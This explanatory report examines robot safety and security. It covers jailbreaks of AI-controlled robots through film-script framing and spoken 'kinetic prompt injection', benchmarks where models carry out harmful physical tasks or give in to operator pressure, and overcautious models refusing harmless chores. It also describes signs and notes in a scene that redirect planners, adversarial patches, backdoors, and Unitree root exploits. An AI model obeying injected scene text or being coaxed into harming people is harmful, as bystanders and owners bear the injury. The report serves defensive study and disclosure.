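In *AI robots can go rogue* (June 2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford reports that in newer tests, a range of AI-controlled robots refused direct commands such as "hit that person" but complied when testers presented the request as dialogue for a film. A commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive.

Barez gives no success rates and does not name the models. The explosives trial closely resembles one that Robey and colleagues ran in 2024. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, cites a 2026 paper in *Science Robotics* by Robey and Barez, so Barez's article may describe some of the older results. The article is weak evidence about current models until someone matches each trial to a model and a date.

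The demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026 used recent models. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that a team called BT6 controlled a Unitree Go2 robot dog with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 and influenced it only through its microphone and camera. Phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context, and the robot behaved more aggressively. The attack, which BT6 calls "kinetic prompt injection", also worked with a code placed in front of the camera.

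BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. The robot may move in ways that conflict with its original task or safety rules, it may take orders from the attacker's context instead of the operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of what it heard earlier. The third class is especially dangerous for a bystander, whose only way to stop the robot may be to tell it to stop. A physical stop button that does not depend on the AI model would still work.

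BT6 reports that the Go2's software also contained a skill named for attacking people and a command for disabling obstacle avoidance. The name alone does not prove what the skill does. Robey and colleagues had used the obstacle-avoidance command in 2024 and say they informed Unitree before publishing, so its presence in 2026 is hard to excuse. Antipov's account gives no trial counts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Speech can also be used to hack a robot. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots to gain root access.

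### Have refusals improved?

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave seven 2026 models the same five unsafe tasks and changed only how the model controlled a pair of tabletop robot arms. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded like chores but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as a pressurised can beside a burner or two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed.

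When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. They refused 25% of the time when writing code for a simulated robot and 19% when commanding the position of its grippers. Telling them what the objects were did not change this. On the real arms, six models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse any trial on the real robot.

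Some of these failures were errors of perception. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. Others were errors of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour them together in 18 of those. In the 174 trials where models went ahead with the can and the burner, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite those dangers in chat. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol stabbed the doll after correctly identifying it.

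A model that stabs a doll might be more careful with a real child. Of the 69 refusals before the arm moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Running this test on people would be unethical, but using a realistic crash-test dummy instead of a toy would make the results more informative.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reported a more encouraging result for some models. It tested six VLMs on eleven tasks in which the instruction was innocent but the scene made it dangerous, such as clearing away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. The share of dangerous actions rose from 14% when the model only advised on what a robot should do to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm.

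Almost all of that rise came from the three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT-6 models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. In 73% of the dangerous episodes across all settings, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

Alt also measured how often models keep refusing when the user insists. After a refusal, a scripted operator reassured the model, then claimed authority over the decision, then complained about the consequences of refusing. None of this gave the model new information about the danger. Models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. An impatient owner could apply this kind of pressure without knowing anything about jailbreaks.

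Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so differences between the models tested can't fully explain why Sun and colleagues' results look so much worse than Alt's. Scoring may be one reason. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, so a robot that attempted something dangerous but failed still counted as compliant, while Alt's simulator recorded whether the dangerous state occurred. Alt's robot also had a command for speaking to the operator, which may have made it easier to decline. Both studies used the same open-source testing software, Inspect Robots, so running each study's tasks under the other's rules should not be difficult.

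The choice of model matters. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot. On average the models violated safety rules 54.4% of the time, and more than half of them did so in most cases. A robot maker that chooses a cheap downloadable model to save on cloud fees may get one that obeys harmful instructions much more often.

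It is harder to say whether refusals have improved since 2024. The three systems in the RoboPAIR study carried out only 9 of 105 direct requests, which looks better than the 2026 results, but those requests stated the harm openly, while most of the requests in Sun and colleagues' study did not. The best closed models now seem fairly good at noticing a danger nobody has mentioned. None of these 2026 benchmarks repeats the RoboPAIR or BadRobot attacks on the newest models, so there is not yet a good basis for saying that robots have become harder to trick.

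More refusals also create problems. Alt found that the safest models sometimes declined harmless tasks. A robot that stops at any hint of danger could leave someone stranded halfway out of a bath, and a stranger could make it stop by shouting a false warning.

### Abuse at home and remote operators

Most people who misuse a household robot will probably know their victims. According to King's College London, Azeem and colleagues based the harmful tasks in their study on FBI reports and on research into abuse through technology, including stalking with AirTags (small tracking devices) and hidden cameras. A humanoid robot adds a camera that can follow someone from room to room and hands that can take things from them.

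The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. The request contains no violent words, and it would be reasonable if the person had asked for it. But taking the aid away can trap someone in a room. Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should move the aid out of reach only with the permission of the person who uses it.

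They also cite work by Winkle and Mulvihill on how an abuser could use a robot for physical, psychological or sexual abuse. The abuser might commit the abuse through the robot or use it to watch the victim, including from a distance, or might damage a robot the victim is fond of. The abuser often doesn't need a jailbreak, because they may own the account, and requests such as "follow her" or "show me the bedroom" look ordinary.

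Better refusals will do little about such requests. Makers would help more by giving every adult in the home their own account, showing clearly when someone is watching through the cameras, and letting anyone present stop the robot and end a remote session. They should also provide a quick way to remove a former partner's access.

A remote operator's commands bypass any planner trained to refuse harmful requests, so no persuasion is needed. The remaining protection comes from the operator's employer and any limits the maker has built into the robot's lower-level controls.

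No authorised operator is known to have deliberately used a humanoid to injure someone. The closest incidents involve intruders and much weaker machines. The investment firm Activant Capital describes strangers who took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, chased pets and shouted obscenities through the speakers. An authorised operator of a humanoid would already have access, and would also control the robot's arms. Makers could reduce the risk by recording who controlled the robot and every movement command they sent, having a second person review sessions, and publishing how often they discipline operators for misuse.

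### Why use a robot at all?

An obvious objection is that anyone who wants to hurt another person has simpler means. They could use a kitchen knife themselves, without jailbreaking a robot, and would handle it much better than today's robots can. Zhang and colleagues make a version of this argument in their ethics statement, where they write that an attacker would need physical access to the robot, a carefully written request, no basic safety monitoring, and a dangerous object already within reach.

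The objection is convincing for a sudden assault. It is weaker when the attacker lives with the victim, because an ordinary home meets most of those conditions. The owner has access to the robot, the kitchen has knives and boiling water, and the Go2 tests suggest that the wording need not be very clever. Some owners may also add the weapon themselves. In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi describes a YouTuber who used a voice command to make a Go2-based robot dog with a flamethrower shoot flames at him.

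A robot also lets an attacker who has access to its app give an order from another city, which provides an alibi and may make violence easier for someone who could not face the victim. Because the robot stays in the house, its owner may also be able to schedule a task for when the victim is asleep or alone. A heater on a timer offers some of the same advantages, but it can't move to the room where the victim is.

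A jailbreak is a poor way to hide a crime, because the cloud service may keep the conversation, and a strange story about a film script would make a detective suspicious. An ordinary request is much easier to pass off as an accident. If an owner asks the robot to put a can on the burner and it obeys, the text looks like a careless request that the robot failed to recognize as dangerous. To tell an accident from a plan, an investigator would need the camera images from before the request, which might show who put the can where the robot found it, and a record of whether the robot had warned the owner.

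## Can an outsider break into the robot's computers?

An outsider can break into at least some humanoid robots. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published several ways to gain root access to Unitree's robots, and two of these methods worked from Bluetooth range without the owner's password. An intruder with root access doesn't need to jailbreak the AI model.

Almost all of the evidence comes from one company, Unitree. A research team with about $20,000 can buy a Unitree G1 and take it apart, while Figure's and Tesla's humanoids are much harder to obtain. The lack of published flaws in those robots may only mean that few independent researchers have looked.

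### Three ways in

An attacker using short-range radio has to be nearby. The owner of a new Unitree robot connects it to the home Wi-Fi through a phone app, which sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). The robot has no record of the phone, so it needs some proof that the phone belongs to the owner, such as someone pressing a button on the robot's body. Unitree's check was inadequate. Its software also didn't check that the network name and password were only text, and not commands for the operating system.

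The robot's programs exchange messages over the local network, which may be the home or office Wi-Fi or the wiring inside the robot. They often use DDS, the messaging system beneath ROS 2. Engineers have often assumed that every program on this network is part of the robot, so programs act on messages without checking who sent them. If the robot shares its network with other devices, a visitor's laptop may be able to send it commands.

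Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes severe security flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker disconnect the real operator and stop them from taking back control. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, knew of no fix when it published its advisory.

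An owner can connect to the robot from another city through the maker's cloud servers, and an intruder may be able to do the same. The servers have to check who is making a request and whether that person is allowed to control that particular robot. Several makers checked the account but not whether it was linked to the robot, so an attacker could sign in with a valid account and connect to a stranger's robot.

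Qu and colleagues mapped all three routes on Unitree's humanoids, along with the sockets on the robot itself.

### The Unitree record

| Disclosed | Flaw | Robots affected | Access gained | Known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Go1 backdoor, CVE-2025-2894 | Go1 robot dog | Full control over the internet | Unitree closed the service |
| September 2025 | UniPwn, CVE-2025-35027 and three others | Go2 and B2 robot dogs; G1, H1 and R1 humanoids | Root, from Bluetooth range | The G1 later had a separate key for each robot |
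| February 2026 | CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 (EDU) | Root, from the local network | Standard version 1.1.11 is not listed as affected |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11, with the Android app | Root, through an altered program | Versions after 1.1.11 are not listed as affected |
| August 2026 | UniBLEed, CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU up to version 1.5.2 | Root, from the local network | Version 1.5.5.0, not independently tested |
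| August 2026 | UniBLEed, CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU up to version 1.5.2 | Root, from Bluetooth range | Cloud check in July 2026, then version 1.5.5.0 |

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree, which now makes the most widely studied humanoid, had shipped its Go1 robot dog with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could use the service to control the robot over the internet. Security researchers call such a hidden entrance a backdoor, whatever the reason it was installed. A company might install one for repairs and then forget about it.

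In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, an exploit that also affected humanoids. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, from the robotics society of the engineering association IEEE, traces it to the robots' Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup and reports that the pair had tried and failed to work with Unitree before going public. The models share the same firmware, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. They also shared one encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could use it on all of them.

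BeyondMachines lists four CVE numbers for UniPwn, with severity scores between 4.7 and 8.2 out of 10. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much of the computer it exposes. A printer with the same flaw could get the same score, so the score is a poor guide to the danger to someone standing next to the robot.

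Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot-security products, published its assessment of the G1 in the same month. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) confirmed the Bluetooth flaw and added the R1 humanoid to the list of affected models. They also found that sound, video and laser scans travelled over the robot's internal network unencrypted, so anyone connected to it could read them.

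In a ten-minute recording, the G1 sent Unitree's servers a report every five minutes with its battery state, joint temperatures and torques, and a list of running programs. The researchers could not confirm that sound or video left the robot, although the paper's abstract calls it a covert surveillance node. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives a rate of about one megabit per second for the same connection, which is several thousand times more than a 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes would need. Either the rate is wrong or the robot was sending something that the recording missed.

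Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless describe the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which would mean the others they have seen are less secure. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although the text describes two keys that every unit shares.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) describes two ways to gain root access to the Go2 robot dog, which Laflamme and Ruikai Peng had investigated for a week. The first, CVE-2026-27509, is a flaw exploitable over the local network. Owners can store their own programs on the Go2, and the software handling these programs accepted new ones without a login (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-27509*, 2026). The second, CVE-2026-27510, involves the Android app in which owners build the programs. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27510 Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* attributes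 it to a missing integrity check, so the robot could run a program that someone had secretly altered.

In both of Laflamme's demonstrations, the planted program ran when someone pressed a key combination on the handheld controller, and it could survive a restart. The intruder might be far away by then, and the owner might trigger the movement unknowingly.

Another shared key turned up that month in the packaging of Unitree's firmware updates. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), there was no publicly documented way at the time to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

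Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published UniBLEed, a pair of flaws that each give root access to the computer controlling the robot's movement, on 27 August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes one of them, the local-network flaw, to three combined weaknesses: an unprotected entrance to the robot's internal messages, an encryption key that any program on the robot could read, and a file upload that didn't properly check where the file would go.

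The Bluetooth flaw affected a design that Unitree had already tried to improve. Each robot had its own key, which it sent out only in an encrypted form that Unitree's servers could decrypt. But the servers decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, as Paganini explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), without checking whether the robot belonged to the account holder. With the key, an attacker could exploit a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software to gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attack that needs no pairing or credentials, which is accurate for the Bluetooth connection, but the published method did need the free account.

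Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, and that alone blocks the published method. Fixing the errors inside the robot took longer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed firmware version on 28 August. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, and someone independent should. Unitree paid him a bounty, and he called the collaboration close to ideal, which is a marked improvement on how the company handled UniPwn.

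New flaws are still appearing. On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed one in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 that lets an attacker run operating-system commands. Its severity score of 9.4 is higher than that of any UniPwn flaw.

### Can one robot infect another?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its author. Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as wormable because an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and attack them. Laflamme tested this with UniBLEed on two G1s in one room, and the attack spread from one to the other.

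At GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai, a hijacked robot passed the exploit to a second robot, and one of them struck a mannequin. The demonstration is valuable because it combines intrusion, spread and a physical blow, which researchers had mostly shown separately. But a mannequin can't step back, as a person might, and people preparing a demonstration can choose the distance and the target.

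Nobody has published a test with more than a few robots, so the speed and reach of a real outbreak are unknown. A worm needs many robots with the same flaw close together, which could happen in a laboratory, a warehouse or a theme park. The robots in Chimelong's parks come from AgiBot, though, and no published evidence shows that they share the flaws in Unitree's robots.

UniBLEed also needed Unitree's cloud to spread, because an infected robot had to get the key for each new robot from it. When Unitree fixed its servers, it stopped the published version from spreading, even to robots that had not been updated. A worm that needed only Bluetooth, as UniPwn did, would be much harder to stop, because owners would have to switch off the robots or their radios and then clean each robot.

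### One break-in, thousands of robots

An attacker who gets into a maker's cloud can reach many robots without a worm. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one man, Sammy Azdoufal, had gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners. Cheap household robots have had several such security failures in 2026, and these failures are the best available guide to what could happen to humanoids once people keep them at home.

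Each Shark vacuum cleaner carried a digital certificate that identified it to the cloud. The certificates gave far too much permission, so anyone who extracted one from a single vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher known as tokay0 took control of a second vacuum he had bought and, on models with the hardware, could obtain live video, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He then monitored one region for 24 hours and saw about 674,000 vacuums send the kind of reply associated with the command feature, but he did not take them over. SharkNinja fixed the fault on its servers in July, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited it.

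A hacked lawnmower can do more harm to an adult than a hacked vacuum cleaner because it has blades. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes a demonstration in May in which a researcher lay down in the path of a hacked mower. The flaws also exposed camera images, locations and Wi-Fi passwords. The OECD's database, whose text for this entry is AI-generated, classifies the case as an incident that has already caused harm. That seems too strong, since the only person in physical danger had volunteered, but the demonstration does show that an intruder could control a dangerous machine.

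The same mistake would be worse in a humanoid built for teleoperation. If the maker's cloud checks only that a user has a valid account, an intruder with an account may be able to use the built-in remote controls of every robot in the fleet. Makers can limit the damage by giving each robot its own credentials and checking on every request that the account is linked to that robot. They could also require someone in the room to accept a remote session by pressing a button on the robot, which an intruder in the cloud could not do.

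### How common are these flaws?

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, with data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
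| Robot flaws that need a network but no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79.1% figure covers drones and AI software as well as robots. Of the flaws outside that 79.1%, only 8 required an attacker to touch the hardware. The other 229, out of 1,134 in total, probably required existing access to the machine's software, such as an account on it, because severity scores normally have a separate category for such flaws.

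These are percentages of known flaws, so they don't show how many robots an outsider could break into. A popular robot that researchers can afford will have many entries, and one that nobody has examined will have none. Researchers may also prefer to look for remote attacks, which get more attention than attacks that require physical access to the robot.

The figure for fixes needs similar care, because a flaw without confirmed evidence of a fix may still have one. UniBLEed lacked such evidence at the end of August, and its fix still has not been independently tested. But 90% of flaws in AI software had a confirmed fix, and the gap between that figure and the one for robots is too large to attribute to poor record-keeping. The judgement about physical safety is the community's own and does not rest on demonstrated attacks. The security firm VicOne, which helped to build the database, also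 has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Hacking with AI

Breaking into a robot used to require knowledge of radio protocols, robot middleware and firmware. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argued in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* that AI has largely removed the need for this expertise. They used CAI, a hacking agent that Alias Robotics develops, on three consumer robots, none of them humanoid: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton for walking, and a HOBOT window cleaner.

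The researchers gave the agent only each product's name. It looked for ways to connect, tested them and wrote working attacks where it could, while a human operator guided it and intervened for safety. It found 38 flaws, and the researchers rated 30 of them high or critical. All the Hookii mowers used the same cloud password, and the cloud's administrator account still had its default password. The agent used a single mower to find 267 others and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

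The paper's most important claim is that CAI is faster than human experts, but the evidence is uneven. CAI needed about 7 hours in total, against an estimated 33 hours for experts. The abstract refers to months of specialised research, while IOActive (2026), the security firm of one of the paper's contributors, estimates that a team in 2017 would have needed days to work out the Hookii attack. The only direct comparison is much less dramatic, as an independent human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their times are not controlled measurements.

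AI may matter more because it lets untrained people break into robots than because it speeds up the work. A test of this would give people with no security training the same robots, give half of them an AI agent, and compare how far each group gets. The March study didn't test this, because security professionals supervised the agent.

The window cleaner accepted commands from any phone in range, and the researchers warn that an attacker could switch off its suction while it clings to a window. In the Hypershell exoskeleton, they found a possible error that might reverse a motor setting, but they did not produce a working attack. The company told them it was not accepting reports of security flaws.

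AI agents have improved since then. In December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding logic errors, in which software does the wrong thing without crashing. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the models found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints. The missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud was an error of this general kind. Makers can use the same tools on their own code before they ship a robot, and they have an advantage because they can see all of the code.

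An AI agent can also run on a hacked robot. In the 2025 assessment of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an agent called CAI on the robot's processor and had it look for ways into Unitree's cloud. The cloud rejected an anonymous login, and the researchers withheld the attempts that used the robot's credentials. The test shows how an intruder might try to get from one robot to the servers that control the rest, but it does not show that the attempt would succeed.

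### From root access to an injury

In a passage that Paganini quotes, Laflamme says an intruder with root access to the G1's movement computer can spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's AI models, tamper with its perception and movement, and disable collision detection and other safety checks. He warns of serious damage if the robot then runs into a child.

Laflamme did not injure anyone or measure the force of a blow, and studies in this field often leave physical effects untested. In *CPExploiter*, Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues found that 76.3% of the drone cyberattack studies they reviewed stopped after confirming a flaw, without testing whether it could cause a meaningful physical effect. Research on humanoids also needs to distinguish between controlling the robot's computer and hurting a person.

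An intruder could easily make a humanoid perform some harmful movements without programming new ones. The robot already has software for walking and balancing, and the G1 can perform a spinning kick. An intruder could start such a routine much as an authorised app does. Making a two-legged robot fall takes even less skill and may do more damage than a punch.

Attacking a particular person is harder. The intruder has to know where that person is, bring the robot within reach and keep it upright while it strikes, probably while watching delayed video. People can often step away from a G1 that is walking oddly towards them, unless they are asleep, very young or unable to walk. An intruder could use the robot's cameras to wait until the person is unable to get away.

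An intruder with root access on one computer still faces some limits. The motors can't exceed their physical strength, and their electronics may limit current or speed unless the intruder can also change the motor firmware. An emergency stop that cuts motor power through its own wiring should work no matter who controls the computer. A stop button in the app offers much less protection, because its command passes through software that the intruder may control.

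Public demonstrations have gone at least as far as physical contact, with the blow at GEEKCon and the stabbing test that Koetsier reported from IROS. In a more useful experiment, a security team would have root access to a humanoid in a closed test area with an instrumented crash dummy. The team could try to make the robot hit the dummy, first with each safety system on and then with it off, and publish the forces. Makers could run this test now without revealing how anyone gained access.

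### Has anyone attacked a humanoid in use?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a malicious attack on a humanoid in use. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes Surve and colleagues' statement that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date", and nothing published since clearly contradicts it. Researchers carried out the break-ins described above, mostly on robots they had bought or had permission to test.

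The official lists, though limited, also record no attacks using these flaws. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that the Bluetooth flaw in UniBLEed was not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) includes an assessment of the Go2 flaw CVE-2026-27509 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew only of a proof of concept. OffSeq had no reports of anyone exploiting the October flaw.

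These lists depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Companies often have software that monitors their office computers for intruders, but a robot in a lobby or a living room may have nothing similar. An intruder with root access may also be able to delete the robot's records. An attack that made a robot stumble could easily be mistaken for a fault.

In the Hookii study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an outside computer had been connected to the mower company's cloud for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The study does not identify the computer's owner, who might have been a contractor, a reseller or another researcher, so the finding does not prove a crime. However, a company that used a default administrator password was unlikely to notice data theft.

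Most intruders would probably rather steal data or demand a ransom than injure a stranger. A hacked robot gives them mobile cameras and microphones, and Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, warns that it can also provide lasting access to an organisation's internal network. However, someone who wants to hurt a particular person may need only one vulnerable robot near the victim.

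Manufacturers could make the public record more reliable by copying each robot's login and command records to storage that the robot cannot alter, and by publishing the number of confirmed intrusions each year. They could also let an independent laboratory examine robots after unexplained movements. Without such checks, the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened.

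## Can text in the surroundings give the robot orders?

Text in a robot's surroundings can change what the robot plans to do. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, signs and notes led AI models to choose a crowded roof for a drone's landing, tell a car to drive on while pedestrians were crossing, and plan harm to living things in simulated homes. Whoever leaves the text does not have to speak to the robot or touch it. Almost all of these tests stopped once the model had made a plan, and none used a humanoid.

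### How a sign becomes an order

Suppose the owner asks for the glass again, but someone has left a note beside the sink telling the robot to do something else with it. A VLM can read the note directly from the camera image, while other designs use separate text-recognition software and add the words to a list of what the robot can see. In both cases, the planner receives the owner's request and the note's text together and has to produce one plan. It has no reliable way to distinguish the owner's order from text that happens to be in the room. If it treats the note as an order, the rest of the robot carries out the changed plan like any other.

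In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues describe environmental prompt injection as a failure of authority rather than vision, because the model interprets the words correctly but misjudges what they are allowed to change. A filter for violent language therefore solves only part of the problem. A stranger's note telling the robot to put the glass in another cupboard is harmless, but it still should not override the owner's request.

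A person reading a note would ask who put it there. A robot usually can't tell this from a camera image, because a manufacturer's warning label and a prankster's sticker both reach it as pixels. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the result "trust boundary confusion" in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*.

### Patches, triggers and rearranged objects

Three other attacks also use things placed in front of the robot, but they work differently and need different defences.

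| Attack | What fails | What the attacker usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written order | The planner treats words in the scene as a command | A place where the robot will look |
| Adversarial patch | The vision software misreads the picture | Access to the model, or to a similar one |
| Trained-in trigger | The model itself, which someone altered before delivery | Access to the training data or model files |
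| Rearranged objects | The model does not foresee what its movement will cause | Access to the room |

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make an AI model misread an image. To a person it may look like coloured noise or an odd texture. In a robot controlled by a VLA, a small error can grow, because a wrong movement changes the camera's view and the new view leads to another wrong movement. Liu and colleagues list patches that push a robot off its path and altered images that make it freeze. In a real room, the pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, and while the camera adjusts its exposure.

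Such patterns often work only on the model they were designed for. Chang and colleagues added computed noise to the images given to an AI agent that edits pictures. With full access to a Qwen model, they got it to follow a misleading goal in 94% of trials. Noise computed on Qwen misled InternVL in at most 14% of trials and GPT-4o in about 1%. Compressing the image as an ordinary JPEG cut the success rate on Qwen from 94% to under 4%. A written order stays readable after that much compression.

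A backdoor is a trigger trained into a model that makes it misbehave when a particular object or phrase appears, as with the UR3e arm described earlier. People who build backdoors try to keep the model's normal performance intact, so a robot that passes ordinary tests may still have one. Liu and colleagues also describe a backdoor designed to survive further training by a buyer. Watching for suspicious signs won't help against this threat, so makers have to check where their models and training data came from.

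Someone can set a trap without any text or pattern. In *EnvTrap*, a separate study from the survey, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged objects so that an ordinary request became dangerous. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might remove something holding up a heavy object. The models completed 80% to 96% of tasks in safe layouts, but the five that directly controlled movement caused the hazard in an average of 83.4% of trapped layouts. The team reports that these models had much less trouble in control tests, where the same objects stood in equally unusual but harmless positions. It saw the same weakness on physical robots. An attacker who already lives with the victim could use this method, and no defence against written orders would detect it.

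### Harmful orders in simulated homes

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested written orders to cause harm in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. They matched 544 views of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms with harmful tasks to make 3,957 combinations. About a third of the tasks involved harming a living thing. Others involved breaking objects, invading privacy, wasting resources or damaging the robot. An LLM wrote a short text for each task, and software pasted it into the robot's camera image.

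| Model | Success on all harmful tasks | Success on tasks that harm living things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 32% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 15% |

The success rate was between 74% and 75% whether the text appeared on a wall, on a table, on the floor or over the camera lens.

More worryingly, Li and colleagues found that the model complied with plainly worded harmful requests 29% of the time when they were given as commands, but 57% of the time when the same wording appeared in the scene. For harm to living things, the figure rose from 15% to 51%. Developers seem to have trained these models to refuse harmful commands from users more reliably than harmful instructions in their surroundings. This fits the earlier finding that models refuse less often when they have to locate something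 in a picture.

The test made the attack easier in one respect, because the paper defines a successful jailbreak as one in which the robot has no instruction from its owner that could compete with the text. That may be true of a robot waiting in a hallway, but not of one that has been told to wash the dishes. GPT-4o classified each response as a success or failure, and the responses were mostly plans. Li and colleagues suggest that the low scores for GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 may partly reflect poor planning. A model that planned better and was equally likely to follow signs would be more dangerous.

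Li and colleagues also tried texts meant to stop the robot from doing harmless chores. Qwen3-VL's success rate at planning chores fell from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 13%. The paper reports GPT-4o's relative drop as 56.6%, but its figures imply about 75%.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, used the same simulator to study several robots that shared a planner running on GPT-4o-mini. The two harmful goals were to break a mug and an egg, and to put a knife in a microwave and close the door, which takes four steps in the right order. The injected text made robots attempt harmful actions and finish fewer of their chores.

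Nagaraja and colleagues added this text directly to the list of things a robot had observed, instead of having the robot read it from an image. They describe their success rates as an upper bound because real text-recognition software would sometimes misread a sign. That is fair for reading errors, but attacks could succeed more often with a more persuasive text or a model more likely to follow instructions. They ran each attack condition only five times, so small differences between conditions mean little.

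In the study, the planner handled a group of robots in one request to the language model, so text seen by one robot could affect the others. Giving each robot its own request reduced the harmful actions but did not eliminate them. A warehouse or care home that runs several humanoids from one planner could have the same problem, and separate requests would be a fairly simple precaution.

### Signs for drones and cars

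In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how drones and a car responded to signs. In one test, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded roof with a sign on it. In another, a car at a crossing had to decide whether to wait for pedestrians. In a third, a drone was looking for a police car, and the sign was on a different car. Software chose the wording and colours of each sign, and the researchers then tested the signs on images that the software had not used.

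| How often the model made the attacker's choice | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

Without a sign, InternVL still chose to drive on in a third of the trials, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its rate. The sign accounted for nearly all of GPT-4o's dangerous choices.

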